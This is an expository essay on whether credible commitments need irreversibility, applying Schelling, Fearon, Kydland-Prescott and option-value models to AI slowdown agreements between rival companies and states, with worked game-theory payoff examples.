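# Does credible commitment require irreversibility? AI agreements, deterrence and the cost of backing out

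## The claim, and what "irreversible" means

In economics and political science, a commitment is an act by which a person, company or state changes its own future options or incentives so that others expect it to act in a certain way. The commitment is credible if others believe it. They have reason to believe it if, when the time comes, carrying it out will be in the actor's interest or beyond the actor's control. An old argument holds that a promise meets this test only if breaking it would harm the actor or is impossible. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), the argument implies that nobody will believe treaties, capability limits and company rules that their makers can easily undo, so a policy of keeping every choice reversible could prevent cooperation.

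Suppose that two rival companies are developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Both think the pace is dangerous, and each would slow down if it were sure the other would too. On the same day, they announce that they will train no larger model for a year. Both still have their chips and engineers, so either could start a training run again overnight. Each has to guess what the other will do in the third month, when investors are restless and a quiet restart might win the market. A company that keeps its word while its rival restarts ends up worse off than if neither had slowed down. Both know this, so both may keep racing even if both chief executives sincerely wanted to stop. Real companies face a similar problem. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that competition puts pressure on every company and country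 not to slow down alone.

A commitment problem arises when all sides would gain from a deal but make none because at least one will later have reason to break it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) gave the example of a kidnapper who loses his nerve and would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would promise not to inform on him, but both know that once free he will have every reason to inform. Schelling suggested that the prisoner confess to some act that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has none to confess, commit one in front of his captor. This would give the prisoner an exit cost, which is everything a party suffers by leaving or breaking an agreement, whether lost money, time or reputation, a legal penalty, or retaliation. A corporation's legal "right" to be sued works similarly. Schelling pointed out that without it nobody would lend to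 the corporation or sign a contract with it.

### The bridge and the mast

A recurring image in writing on the subject is the general who burns the bridge behind him. Schelling works through the enemy's reasoning in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military strategy. The enemy thinks you will run if he keeps advancing, and as long as the bridge stands he is probably right, since running will be your best choice when he arrives. If you burn it, you can't run even if you would prefer to, and he has to decide what to do about an army that can only fight. Schelling took a similar case from the Greek commander Xenophon, who placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine when he wanted to deter an attack. When Xenophon had to charge a hill, he left its defenders a way to escape.

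The second image is Ulysses at the mast. In Samuel Butler's 1900 translation of Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his rowers' ears with wax and has them tie him hand and foot, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he frowns at them to let him go, two of the men add more rope. They untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

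*Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) distinguishes strategic from nonstrategic precommitment. A general who burns the bridge behind his army precommits strategically, to influence an opponent. He trusts his own future judgement, but the enemy is counting on him to retreat when he has good reason to. Ulysses precommits nonstrategically when he has himself tied to the mast, because he expects his own judgement to go wrong. His problem is time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best today will no longer look best to him when the time comes to act. The two cases also differ in who can undo the binding. Nobody can unburn the bridge, whereas the crew could free Ulysses at any time, though he could not free himself.

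A slowdown in AI would need some of both. Each company has to convince its rival, as the general does, and also has to worry about its own board in a bad quarter. The political theorist Jon Elster (2000) raises a further complication in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*. He had earlier treated constitutions as a people's way of tying itself to the mast, but he changed his mind, partly because the historian Jens Arup Seip remarked that politicians only ever want to tie other people's hands, never their own. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and he notes that Ulysses also put wax in other men's ears. The leaders who sign an AI treaty will mostly be binding their successors, and perhaps firms and countries that took no part in the negotiations.

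### Irreversibility as a scale

Schelling described the tactics he had in mind as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". His examples show that "irreversible" is a matter of degree. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay no more than $16,000. The seller knows both facts and holds out for more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so the seller can take $16,000 or nothing. The buyer can still break his commitment, but he would lose more than $1,000 by doing so.

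The size of the forfeit matters. At $1,000, the buyer would still come out ahead at any price below $19,000, so the seller could keep pushing. A $4,000 forfeit uses up all the buyer's gain from a higher price, and a larger one adds no bargaining power. The commitment also depends on who can cancel the bet. As Schelling noted, the seller could offer the third person a small sum to call it off, and the haggling would start again. Dutta (2024) formally models bargaining in which a party can always back down from its demand but loses something by doing so.

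Irreversibility in this sense, the degree to which a step is slow, costly or impossible to undo, has physical, legal, political and reputational components.

Physical irreversibility is the easiest kind to see. Schelling wrote that two countries that want to agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to make the island useless. The AI counterpart would be dismantling chips instead of switching them off.

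The legal part consists of penalties and of rules about who may change a rule. In Spinoza's extreme example, which Elster discusses in the chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound*, the kings of Persia could not repeal a law once it was established, even though their subjects worshipped them as gods.

Leaders can make a commitment politically hard to abandon by arranging for their own supporters to punish a retreat. In Schelling's example, union officials stir up the members before a wage negotiation, so that the officials would lose their posts if they settled for less. Reputation works in a similar way but before a wider audience, which must be able to see both the promise and whether the promiser kept it. This weakness matters a great deal for AI, because a company that can restart training in secret has not staked much of its reputation on stopping.

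Only the physical component works without anyone enforcing it. The other three depend on courts, voters, customers or rivals to penalize backing out, and they may prefer not to when the time comes. A dismantled chip stays dismantled whatever they prefer, though someone could make another.

### What exactly cannot be undone

Discussions of irreversible AI agreements tend to run together three different things: the agreement, its effects, and the AI development that it restrains.

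For the agreement, the test is whether a party can leave, how fast, and what it would lose by leaving. In Schelling's account, a promise is a commitment to the other side in the bargain, so the other side can release you from it, whereas nobody can release you from a burnt bridge. An AI agreement could be very hard for one party to leave alone, which is what credibility requires, and still be quite easy for all the parties to end together.

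The effects of an agreement are irreversible to the extent that a party that has left cannot rebuild what it gave up. A useful measure is breakout time, which is how long a party would need to regain the capability after deciding to leave or cheat. The two companies above have a breakout time of one night. If they had dismantled their data centres, it might be a year or more, even if either could quit the agreement tomorrow by sending a letter. Conversely, a treaty could bar parties from lawfully leaving for twenty years but only require them to idle chips that anyone can switch back on. The arms control literature mostly uses "irreversibility" to describe effects, while the legal literature on constitutions is mostly about the rules.

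For the AI development, the test is whether anyone can recall a capability once it is out, which depends on how the developer releases it. When a model runs only on its maker's computers, the maker or a government can withdraw it. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) recounts how a US export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and how the company negotiated their release in two and a half weeks. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them, and no order will bring the copies back. Knowledge of how to build such a system is even harder to recall.

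### The case for keeping choices open

The opposing concern is that people should be able to change course with a technology they do not yet understand. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known its option value, and for AI it is large. A government that caps compute, the processing power used to train or run AI systems, may find two years later that developers can get the same results with a tenth as much. The cap is then a nuisance if the government can amend it, but otherwise it is useless or harmful. Another objection is that irreversible commitments are unfair to later generations. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a constitution ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people's lives today, and why a minority of citizens should be able to block its amendment.

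Schelling met this concern in the Pentagon of the 1960s, where the principle was that the country should have plenty of options in responding to an enemy. He called this a good principle but added a contrary one, that some options are an embarrassment because the enemy can see them too. He thought deterrence usually fails when someone spots a way out that the government neglected to close.

"Keep everything reversible" is an ambiguous instruction for AI. It could mean that agreements should set limits that are easy to lift, or that the technology itself should be strictly limited, because publishing a model's weights is among the hardest steps to reverse. These readings conflict if nobody trusts limits that are easy to lift. A government that insists on flexible agreements may then end up with a development it cannot take back. The rest of the argument depends on whether such limits do fail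 to win trust, which is an empirical question.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that credibility requires irreversibility may mean any of three things, and accepting one does not oblige them to accept the others.

The first is that a cost of undoing is *necessary* for anyone to believe a promise. In its strictest form this is false. As Schelling observed, nobody doubts that American troops would defend California, and the government need not cut off their retreat to prove it, because it will want to defend California anyway. The claim has to be about promises that someone will later be tempted to break. Even then it risks becoming a truism. If exit cost includes lost reputation and retaliation, then almost any promise that a tempted party keeps was costly to break. The narrower claim worth arguing about is that the parties must deliberately make their steps hard to undo, beyond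 what a breach would ordinarily cost them.

Schelling himself gave a reason to doubt the narrower version. In his example, two people would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did, but neither trusts the other to pay second. So they split their gifts into many small instalments and take turns paying. Either can stop at any time, which keeps the other paying.

The second version is that a cost of undoing is *sufficient*, so others will believe a commitment if the cost is high enough. Homer has a counterexample later in the same book. Ulysses makes his crew swear not to touch the cattle of the sun god. They keep the oath while the food lasts, then break it when they are starving, even though they know the penalty. Eurylochus, who talks them into it, says he would rather drown at once than die slowly of hunger. Even so severe a penalty failed because keeping the oath had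 become worse. A cost can also fail because the other side doesn't know about it, as when the seller hasn't heard of the house buyer's bet.

The third version, that *more is always better*, is false because a stronger commitment can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose the seller in the house example will instead accept no less than $17,000, and the buyer does not know this. With a forfeit of $1,000, they can still trade at $18,000, and each comes out $1,000 ahead. With a forfeit of $5,000, the purchase would cost the buyer at least $22,000, so the sale falls through even though the house is worth $3,000 more to him than to her.

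No single kind of evidence can settle all three versions.

| Evidence | What it can test | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | Whether a version follows from stated assumptions about what the parties want and know | Whether real governments and firms fit the assumptions |
| Experiments with people | What changes when only the cost of backing out changes | Behaviour at high stakes, over years, among organisations |
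| Experiments with AI agents | The same, over far more runs, and how AI negotiators behave | How the people who sign treaties behave |
| Statistics on treaties and constitutions | Whether stricter exit terms go with longer life or better compliance | Whether the terms caused it |
| Histories of arms control | What the parties feared, and how agreements came apart | How often the pattern holds |
| Analyses of deterrence | How threats gain or lose belief | Many successes, since nobody carries out a threat that works |
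| Trials of personal self-binding | Whether people accept binding, and whether it helps them | Anything about a rival |
| The record of AI companies | What the actual parties did under pressure | Long-run behaviour, or behaviour under a binding treaty |

The gap in the first row has drawn the sharpest criticism. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), a critique of Schelling's work on bargaining, argues that the habits of microeconomics led him to misdescribe what happened over Cuba and Vietnam, cases he used as illustrations. If that is right, it weakens the assumption that statesmen reason as the logic of the burnt bridge requires, though it doesn't affect the logic itself.

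The claim that commitments become more credible as the cost of backing out rises is the hardest version to test outside a laboratory, because it requires cases that differ in that cost and little else. Treaties seldom provide such cases because states choose their own exit terms, and a state that already intends to stay has the least reason to object to strict ones.

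## Formal models: why a promise that is free to break is not believed

Two states are developing advanced AI, and each must choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3. A state that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If both race, each gets 1. These payoffs, in arbitrary units, measure how good the outcome is for each state, counting everything it cares about.

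| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding. Racing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by holding. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Schelling drew a game with the same structure to show what promises are for.

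If the two states talk first and both promise to hold, the eight payoffs stay the same. A still does better by racing, and B can work this out. Economists call such promises cheap talk, meaning statements that can be made or broken without penalty.

Cheap talk can be enough in a slightly different game. If racing alone were worth only 2, perhaps because a reckless AI programme endangers the country that runs it, each state would want to hold as long as it expected the other to. They would only have to tell each other so. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, finds it farfetched that two states would fail to do that. People who say that nobody can win an AI race are in effect claiming that states face this game. If both governments believed them, the case for exit costs would be much weaker. The argument below matters if at least one government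 thinks it would gain by racing alone.

### The same failure without a rival

A promise that is free to break can be disbelieved even when there is no opponent. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) considered a government that wants what its citizens want and knows exactly what its policies will do. Their simplest example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government can announce that it will never pay for dams and levees, and people who believed this would live elsewhere. But once houses stand there, protecting them is the best policy. People know this, so they build on the plain, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

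AI regulators could face the same problem as the government in the flood plain example. A government might announce that it will never license a model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. But once a company has trained one and hospitals are asking for it, the training cost is sunk and granting a licence may well be the sensible decision. Companies that foresee this will train the model despite the announcement.

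Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if the government's choice in each period is the best one, given what has already happened and that it will choose the same way later. The best overall plan usually fails this test. What the government does in the second period affects what people do in the first, because they anticipate it. But once the second period arrives, people have already acted, so the government no longer has any reason to consider that effect.

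Their main application was inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when prices rise faster than people expected. Suppose each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point, each point of unemployment does 4 units of harm, and inflation does harm equal to the square of its rate. The government's best choice is then 2% inflation whatever people expect, because up to that point a little more inflation does less harm than the unemployment it removes. People work this out and expect 2%, so unemployment stays at its natural rate and the country is 4 units worse off than if the government had been held to zero inflation.

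Stokey (2003) remarks in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that this problem arises even in a society of identical households, not just under a greedy despot whose citizens have an obvious reason to complain. Kydland and Prescott also insisted that short-sightedness is not the cause, since the government in their model takes the whole future into account every time it chooses. This insight was part of the work for which they received the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

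The constraint that makes a promise credible can be fairly weak. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but few people would seriously propose that. Kydland and Prescott observe that the usual question is how long a patent should last. A legislature could repeal its patent law by an ordinary vote, yet companies still spend heavily on inventions.

### How large the exit cost has to be

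If either state loses an amount *c* when it races after promising to hold, racing alone is now worth 5 − *c* and racing together is worth 1 − *c*.

- If B holds, A does better by holding when 3 is more than 5 − *c*, so when *c* is above 2.
- If B races, A does better by holding when 0 is more than 1 − *c*, so when *c* is above 1.

Once *c* exceeds 2, holding is each state's best choice whatever the other does, so B can believe A's promise without assuming that A has good intentions. The threshold is the temptation to race, which is the 5 that a lone racer gets minus the 3 that it gives up. Raising *c* from 3 to 3,000 changes nothing, because both states already hold and neither incurs it. Total irreversibility is the case in which *c* is infinite. Dan Reiter describes the tying of hands that Schelling recommended as making it "impossible or excessively costly" to renege, and in this game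 making it excessively costly is enough.

A penalty that is too low can be worse than none. If *c* is 0.5, both states still race, and each gets 0.5 after the penalty, compared with 1 without an agreement. If *c* is 1.5, each prefers to race if it expects the other to hold, and to hold if it expects the other to race. The bolder state then races and gets 3.5, while the other holds and gets nothing. Some of this waste disappears if the racer pays the penalty to the other state, because the payments cancel out when both race, but the threshold is still 2.

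There are two good reasons to set *c* well above the threshold. First, breaches may go unnoticed. If a state that races is penalized only when caught, and inspectors catch one breach in ten, *c* has to exceed 20. Better inspection would reduce the penalty needed. Second, the temptation to race can grow. If AI advances until racing alone is worth 9, the threshold rises from 2 to 6, and a penalty that was ample when the states signed can become too small to deter racing.

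The model leaves open where *c* comes from. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he thought of commitment in graduate school, while reading reviews of the book that founded game theory, and wrote the idea up after five years around foreign-aid and military negotiations. The resulting essay, which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), is mostly about who can find a way to bind themselves. He found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to do this. He also pointed out that the parties may have to base a bargain on something they can observe, even if they care about something else. Employers pay salesmen by sales because they cannot measure effort. For the same reason, states that want to limit dangerous AI will probably have to limit chips or training runs, and the exit cost will then apply to breaking those limits.

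Schelling also noticed that both sides need to bind themselves only if they move at the same time. Suppose A moves first and B faces an exit cost above 2 if it races after A has held. If A holds, B will hold and A gets 3. If A races, B will race and A gets 1. So A holds, although only B has made a binding promise. In the game, A cannot take back its move, but a state that held back in January can start racing in March. The one-sided arrangement therefore works only if A's restraint is slow to undo, or if the two states proceed in steps so small that neither loses much if the other stops holding back.

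### Tying hands and sinking costs

Governments often try to prove their sincerity by spending money. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) called this sinking costs and distinguished it from tying hands, the kind of commitment discussed in the last few paragraphs. A leader who sinks costs spends the money at the outset and can't recover it whatever happens next, whereas a leader who ties hands is penalized only for backing down, for example by angry voters who heard the pledge.

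Sunk costs do not stop the two states from racing. If each spends 2 on a signing ceremony, every payoff in the table falls by 2, and racing is still better than holding. Nor do sunk costs reveal what kind of state one is dealing with here. Suppose B would hold if it were sure that A would, and A may be either wary, so that racing alone is worth only 2 to it, or ambitious, so that it is worth 5. If B trusts a wary A, both hold and A gets 3 instead of 1, a gain of 2. If B trusts an ambitious A, A races and gets 5 instead of 1, a gain of 4. An ambitious state would therefore spend whatever a wary one would to win B's trust. An exit cost of 3 works much better. A wary state never incurs it, because it would not race alone anyway, and an ambitious state holds, because racing alone is now worth only 2 to it.

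Fearon was studying crises, in which leaders want to show that they will fight. A sunk cost can be informative there because a state that values the prize more will spend more to get it. But leaders in the model do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. They also never bluff with either kind of signal. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders do bluff and called the discrepancy a puzzle. Part of the answer may be that real signals combine the two kinds. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) modelled mobilisation, which costs money whether or not war follows and also raises the chance of winning, and found that bluffing becomes possible.

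Dismantling a data centre also has two effects. The state loses money, which by itself proves little in this game, but it would also need time and more money to race later, which lowers the value of racing. A rival should judge the dismantling by the second effect. Demolishing an old facility that its owner was about to replace might be expensive and still be worthless as a commitment.

States could also pay a deposit. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) calls costs "reducible" when the signaller pays them at the start and can later offset them by following through. If each racing state hands over 3 and recovers it only by holding, the deposit has the same effect as an exit cost of 3. In Quek's experiments, high costs made every kind of signal more credible, but low costs did so only when they were reducible. A deposit also has the practical advantage that someone else already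 has the money, which matters a great deal when the offender may become too powerful to punish.

### Reputation instead of exit costs

So far the two states have met only once. If they expect to meet again, they may keep a promise with no penalty attached, because breaking it would spoil later dealings. Schelling thought many agreements hold only for this reason. He suggested that adversaries keep some minor disputes available for practice, so each can show the other that it understands the value of being trusted.

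Let *d* be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with this one. It is lower if the state is impatient or if there may be no next round. Each state plans to hold until the other races, and then to race forever.

- Holding for ever brings 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total.
- Racing now brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Holding is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, that is, if *d* is at least 0.5. A state that values the next round at least half as much as this one will keep its word.

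Lost reputation is an exit cost that nobody had to design. A state that races gives up 2 in each later round, and at *d* = 0.5 those losses add up to 2, the same as the exit-cost threshold above. So if calling irreversibility necessary means that parties must deliberately make their steps hard to undo, the claim is false in this game whenever they are patient enough and can see what the other does.

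Reputation still has two well-known weaknesses. Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because if each state expects the other to race in every round, each does best by racing too. Cooperation also depends on there being no known last round. If both states know that the tenth round is the last, neither has a reason to keep the agreement in that round. Neither then has anything to lose by racing in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

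### When one round can decide the rest

AI adds a more serious weakness. Suppose that a state that races alone has a chance *p* of winning permanently. It might get a system that speeds up its own research so much that the other never catches up. If it wins, it takes 5 in every later round. If it doesn't, both race from then on and get 1 each. The value of racing alone is now

5 + *d*(1 + 4*p*)/(1 − *d*),

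and holding is at least as good only if *d*(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.5. With *p* at 0.25, *d* must be at least 0.67. With *p* at 0.5, *d* must be 1, so the states would have to care as much about the distant future as about today. Above 0.5, even that isn't enough.

An exit cost *c* can make up the difference if it is at least (2 − 4*d*(1 − *p*))/(1 − *d*), or zero when that expression is negative.

| Chance that a lone racer wins for good | Weight on the future needed without an exit cost | Exit cost needed when *d* = 0.9 |
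|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.75 | none is enough | 11 |
| 1 | none is enough | 20 |

The last column shows how abruptly the required penalty rises with the chance of permanent victory. At 40%, two patient states need no penalty. At 75%, they need one more than five times as large as in the single-round game. Patience helps cooperation in ordinary repeated play because patient states care more about future punishment. But when *p* is above 0.5, a state that defects is more likely to win the prize than to be punished, so the more it cares about the future, the larger the exit cost has to be.

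The penalty is also hard to collect, because a state that has won for good can refuse to pay a fine and need not care what others think of it. The only penalties that matter are those it bears before it wins, such as losing a deposit it has already handed over or having to spend time rebuilding its data centres. This is the best argument in the models for physical irreversibility in AI agreements, and it depends on *p* being high.

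Fearon makes the same point with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Neither can rely on punishing treachery later, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the victim may be dead. In Fearon's formal version, where states bargain over a prize worth 1, no peace is self-enforcing if striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. If a first strike raises that chance from 40% to 60%, a self-enforcing peace requires combined costs of at least a fifth of the prize.

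Fearon also doubts that history has many pure cases of this kind. Leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. It is similarly doubtful whether a lead of a few months in AI would be permanent. Nobody knows *p*, and governments will act on their beliefs about it.

The parties can also change *p*, the chance that a racer wins for good within one round. A round in this model lasts as long as it takes the other side to notice and respond. If inspectors can spot a secret training run within a week, the racer gets only a week's head start, and *p* may be small. Faster detection also raises *d* by bringing the next round closer. Slower breakout lowers *p* too, since a state that must first rebuild its chips is unlikely to win before its rival reacts. Monitoring and physical limits are therefore partial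 substitutes. Reputation could support an AI agreement if the parties see breaches quickly or if breaches take a long time to give an advantage.

### Growing power and the fear of a bad peace

A state may also go to war because it expects to fall behind, even if its rival has broken no promise. In Fearon's model of preventive war, states A and B divide something worth 1 in every round, and A is getting stronger. Each round, A proposes how much to take, and B accepts or fights. The winner of a war takes everything from then on.

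For example, suppose A's chance of winning a war is 30% now and 80% from the next round on, *d* is 0.9, and each side loses 1 by fighting. All rounds together are worth 10. If B fights now, it has a 70% chance of winning the 10 and loses 1, so fighting is worth 6. If B waits, A will be strong enough to demand 0.9 in every later round, the most B would accept without fighting. Even if A takes nothing today, B gets only 1 now and 0.1 in each later round, worth 1.9 in total. B attacks because that is less than the 6 it expects from fighting now.

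Both sides would have preferred a deal to war. If A took 0.35 in every round forever, A would get 3.5 and B would get 6.5, whereas war gives them 2 and 6. But A can't commit to that deal, because once it is strong it will gain 0.55 a round by raising its demand, or 5.5 over all the later rounds. B fears the peace terms it will have to accept then, rather than a later attack. An exit cost above 5.5 would prevent the war, but a sincere assurance would not.

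Fearon illustrates the model with the First World War. German leaders ran serious risks in 1914 partly because they feared that Russia's military power would keep growing. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but once it was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy there, so the promise was not worth making. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, but did not cause the war by itself.

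A similar problem arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. Before the Winter War of 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns feared he would use them to press for more. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism is behind all the commitment problems that Fearon describes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies it to states racing to build superhuman AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one of them succeeds.

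The model also suggests a remedy other than penalties. A rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, since doing so may prevent an attack. A country on the verge of a decisive AI lead might cap its own compute out of self-interest, but the cap would have to be hard to lift, or the other side would still expect the bad peace. Fearon adds that war over territory is possible in such a model only if even the smallest transfer causes a large jump in one side's chances of winning a war. The parties to an AI agreement can adjust it as they go if capability grows in small steps, but they have to settle more in advance, when they trust each other least, if it grows in leaps.

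### Commitments that others see imperfectly

All these calculations assume that each side knows what the other has done. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice can eliminate the advantage of committing.

In the arrangement where A holds first and B is bound by a promise to hold if A has held, suppose that B now relies on a monitoring report that is right 99% of the time. If B is certain that A will hold, B will treat a report that A is racing as an error and hold anyway to avoid the exit cost. But if B is going to ignore the alarm, A can race and get 5. B therefore cannot be certain that A will hold, and the agreement breaks down. Monitoring restrains A less when B is more confident that A will hold.

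A small cost of observing a commitment can also undermine it. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Várdy (2013) found that if the second mover has to pay a little to observe the first mover's action, the outcome in many standard games is the same as if it could not observe at all. A government that is sure its treaty partner will comply has no reason to pay for inspections, and the partner knows this.

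Bagwell's result holds only if each player settles on one action for certain. van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that players may randomise. Bagwell's game then always has a further equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone, and when there is little noise its outcome is close to that of perfect observation. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, show how this works in a small game. With 1% noise, the leader commits 99% of the time. Because the leader occasionally defects, a report that it has not committed is as likely to be true as false. The follower therefore has reason to take the report seriously and acts on it about half the time, which is just enough to keep the leader from defecting more often.

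In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extended the analysis to any number of players. They found that, except for special payoffs, at least one outcome reachable with perfect observation remains reachable when observation is slightly noisy.

Huck and Müller also had students play their game for money. Each version had 20 leaders, who played five rounds against changing partners. With 1% noise, 13 leaders committed in the first round and 19 in the last, whereas none would have committed in Bagwell's equilibrium. With 10% noise, the numbers were 7 and 14. With no noise, they were 15 and 14, apparently because some players got bored and tried something else. Commitment survived slight noise, but with 10% noise most leaders did not commit at first and needed several rounds to learn that committing earned them more. Governments negotiating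 a limit on AI would be like those first-round players, and the error rate of their monitoring may well be higher than 10%.

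## Formal models: what is lost by being bound too tightly

In the hold-or-race game so far, an exit cost above the temptation of 2 is enough to make both states hold. Neither state ever incurs that cost, so raising it does no harm until we allow for a state having a good reason to leave.

Suppose that after the two states sign, an emergency occurs with probability *q*. For example, a country outside the agreement might buy enough chips to draw level with them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses this case to decide how much notice a departing state should give. In an emergency, a state that stays in the agreement gets −6, and one that leaves gets 0 minus the exit cost *c*.

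Before subtracting the exit cost *c*, a state gains 2 by leaving in ordinary times and 6 by leaving in an emergency. If *c* is between 2 and 6, it will stay in ordinary times and leave in an emergency. Nobody has to check whether the emergency is real, because a state gains by leaving only if it is. If *c* is above 6, neither state leaves even in an emergency, so an exit cost of 7 binds them as tightly as an infinite one.

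When deciding whether to sign, each state compares the treaty with the alternative, a race worth 1.

- An unbreakable treaty pays 3 with probability 1 − *q* and −6 with probability *q*, so it is worth 3 − 9*q*. States will join if *q* is at most 2/9, or about 22%.
- A treaty with an exit cost of 2 pays 3 with probability 1 − *q* and −2 with probability *q*, so it is worth 3 − 5*q*. States will join if *q* is at most 40%. (At exactly 2 a tempted state is indifferent, and the example supposes that it holds.)

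If the chance of an emergency (*q*) is 30%, the weaker treaty is worth 1.5 and both states sign it. The unbreakable one is worth 0.3, so they race instead of signing. Each unit of exit cost between 2 and 6 lowers the treaty's value by *q* and prevents no further cheating. Some exit cost is therefore necessary, but more irreversibility is not always better. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) similarly attributes governments' reluctance to make strong exchange rate commitments largely to the high cost of reneging.

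The states would do even better if inspectors could confirm an emergency and the treaty then let both states leave without penalty. Such a treaty would be worth 3 − 3*q*, and states would join if *q* was at most two-thirds.

| Chance of an emergency | Unbreakable treaty | Exit cost of 2 | Free exit in a confirmed emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
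| 30% | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 40% | −0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 60% | −2.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

The example assumes that both states agree on *q*, care only about average outcomes, and face the emergency at the same time. The −6 is illustrative, and the value of 1 for racing already allows for whatever an outsider might do if the states race. The example also treats the exit cost as pure waste, though in practice it might go to the other party. The most doubtful assumption is that signing does not affect *q*. An outsider can catch up more easily with countries that are holding back, so a strict, long agreement could cause the emergency that makes its members want to leave.

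Without such an outsider, *q* is near zero and the right to leave is worth almost nothing. Finke would then drop the withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave for good after giving notice.

### Option value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the general principle in 1974 for land that a government could develop or preserve. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it in a two-period model where development is irreversible and its future benefits are uncertain until the second period begins.

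Suppose that next year everyone will learn whether developing the land is worth 6 more than preserving it or 4 less, with even odds. Development is worth 1 more on average, so a planner who relies on averages will build now. A planner who waits will build only after good news, which gives an average gain of 3. Waiting is therefore worth 2 more than building now, before counting any benefit from having the development a year early. This difference is the option value, and the planner should build now only if the benefit of having the development early exceeds it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar choice over a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris, and proved that planners who substitute averages for uncertain values take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

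Signing an unbreakable treaty is an irreversible step of this kind. In the emergency game, the right to leave with a penalty of *c* is worth *q*(6 − *c*). When *q* is 30% and *c* is 2, this equals 1.2, the difference between the first two treaties in the table.

Fisher stresses that being able to postpone a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting and can still act on it. A government gains nothing from flexibility if it expects to know no more about AI in two years than it does today, or if it could not leave an agreement in time. The OECD adds in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a protective policy can be irreversible too, for example when firms buy specialised equipment to comply with it.

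### Release at a price

Lohmann (1992) applied the idea of a commitment that can be broken at a cost to central banks. A government wants people to believe that inflation will stay low, but it also wants help from monetary policy in a deep recession. In the model, it appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and keeps the right to dismiss the banker at a cost. In ordinary times the cost exceeds anything the government would gain from dismissal, so the banker can keep inflation low. In an extreme recession dismissal would be worth the cost, and the banker, foreseeing this, gives way far enough to keep the job. Similarly, if the parties to an AI agreement can see that one of them has good reason to leave despite the exit cost, they may amend the terms before it does.

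Trade agreements put the price of backing out in an escape clause, which lets a party suspend an obligation in stated circumstances while remaining in the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that have promised each other low tariffs. In every period, each government faces unpredictable pressure from its own industries, which determines how much it would gain by raising tariffs. It keeps tariffs low unless that gain exceeds the price *k* of using the escape clause, in which case it pays *k*, raises tariffs for one period and then returns to the agreed level.

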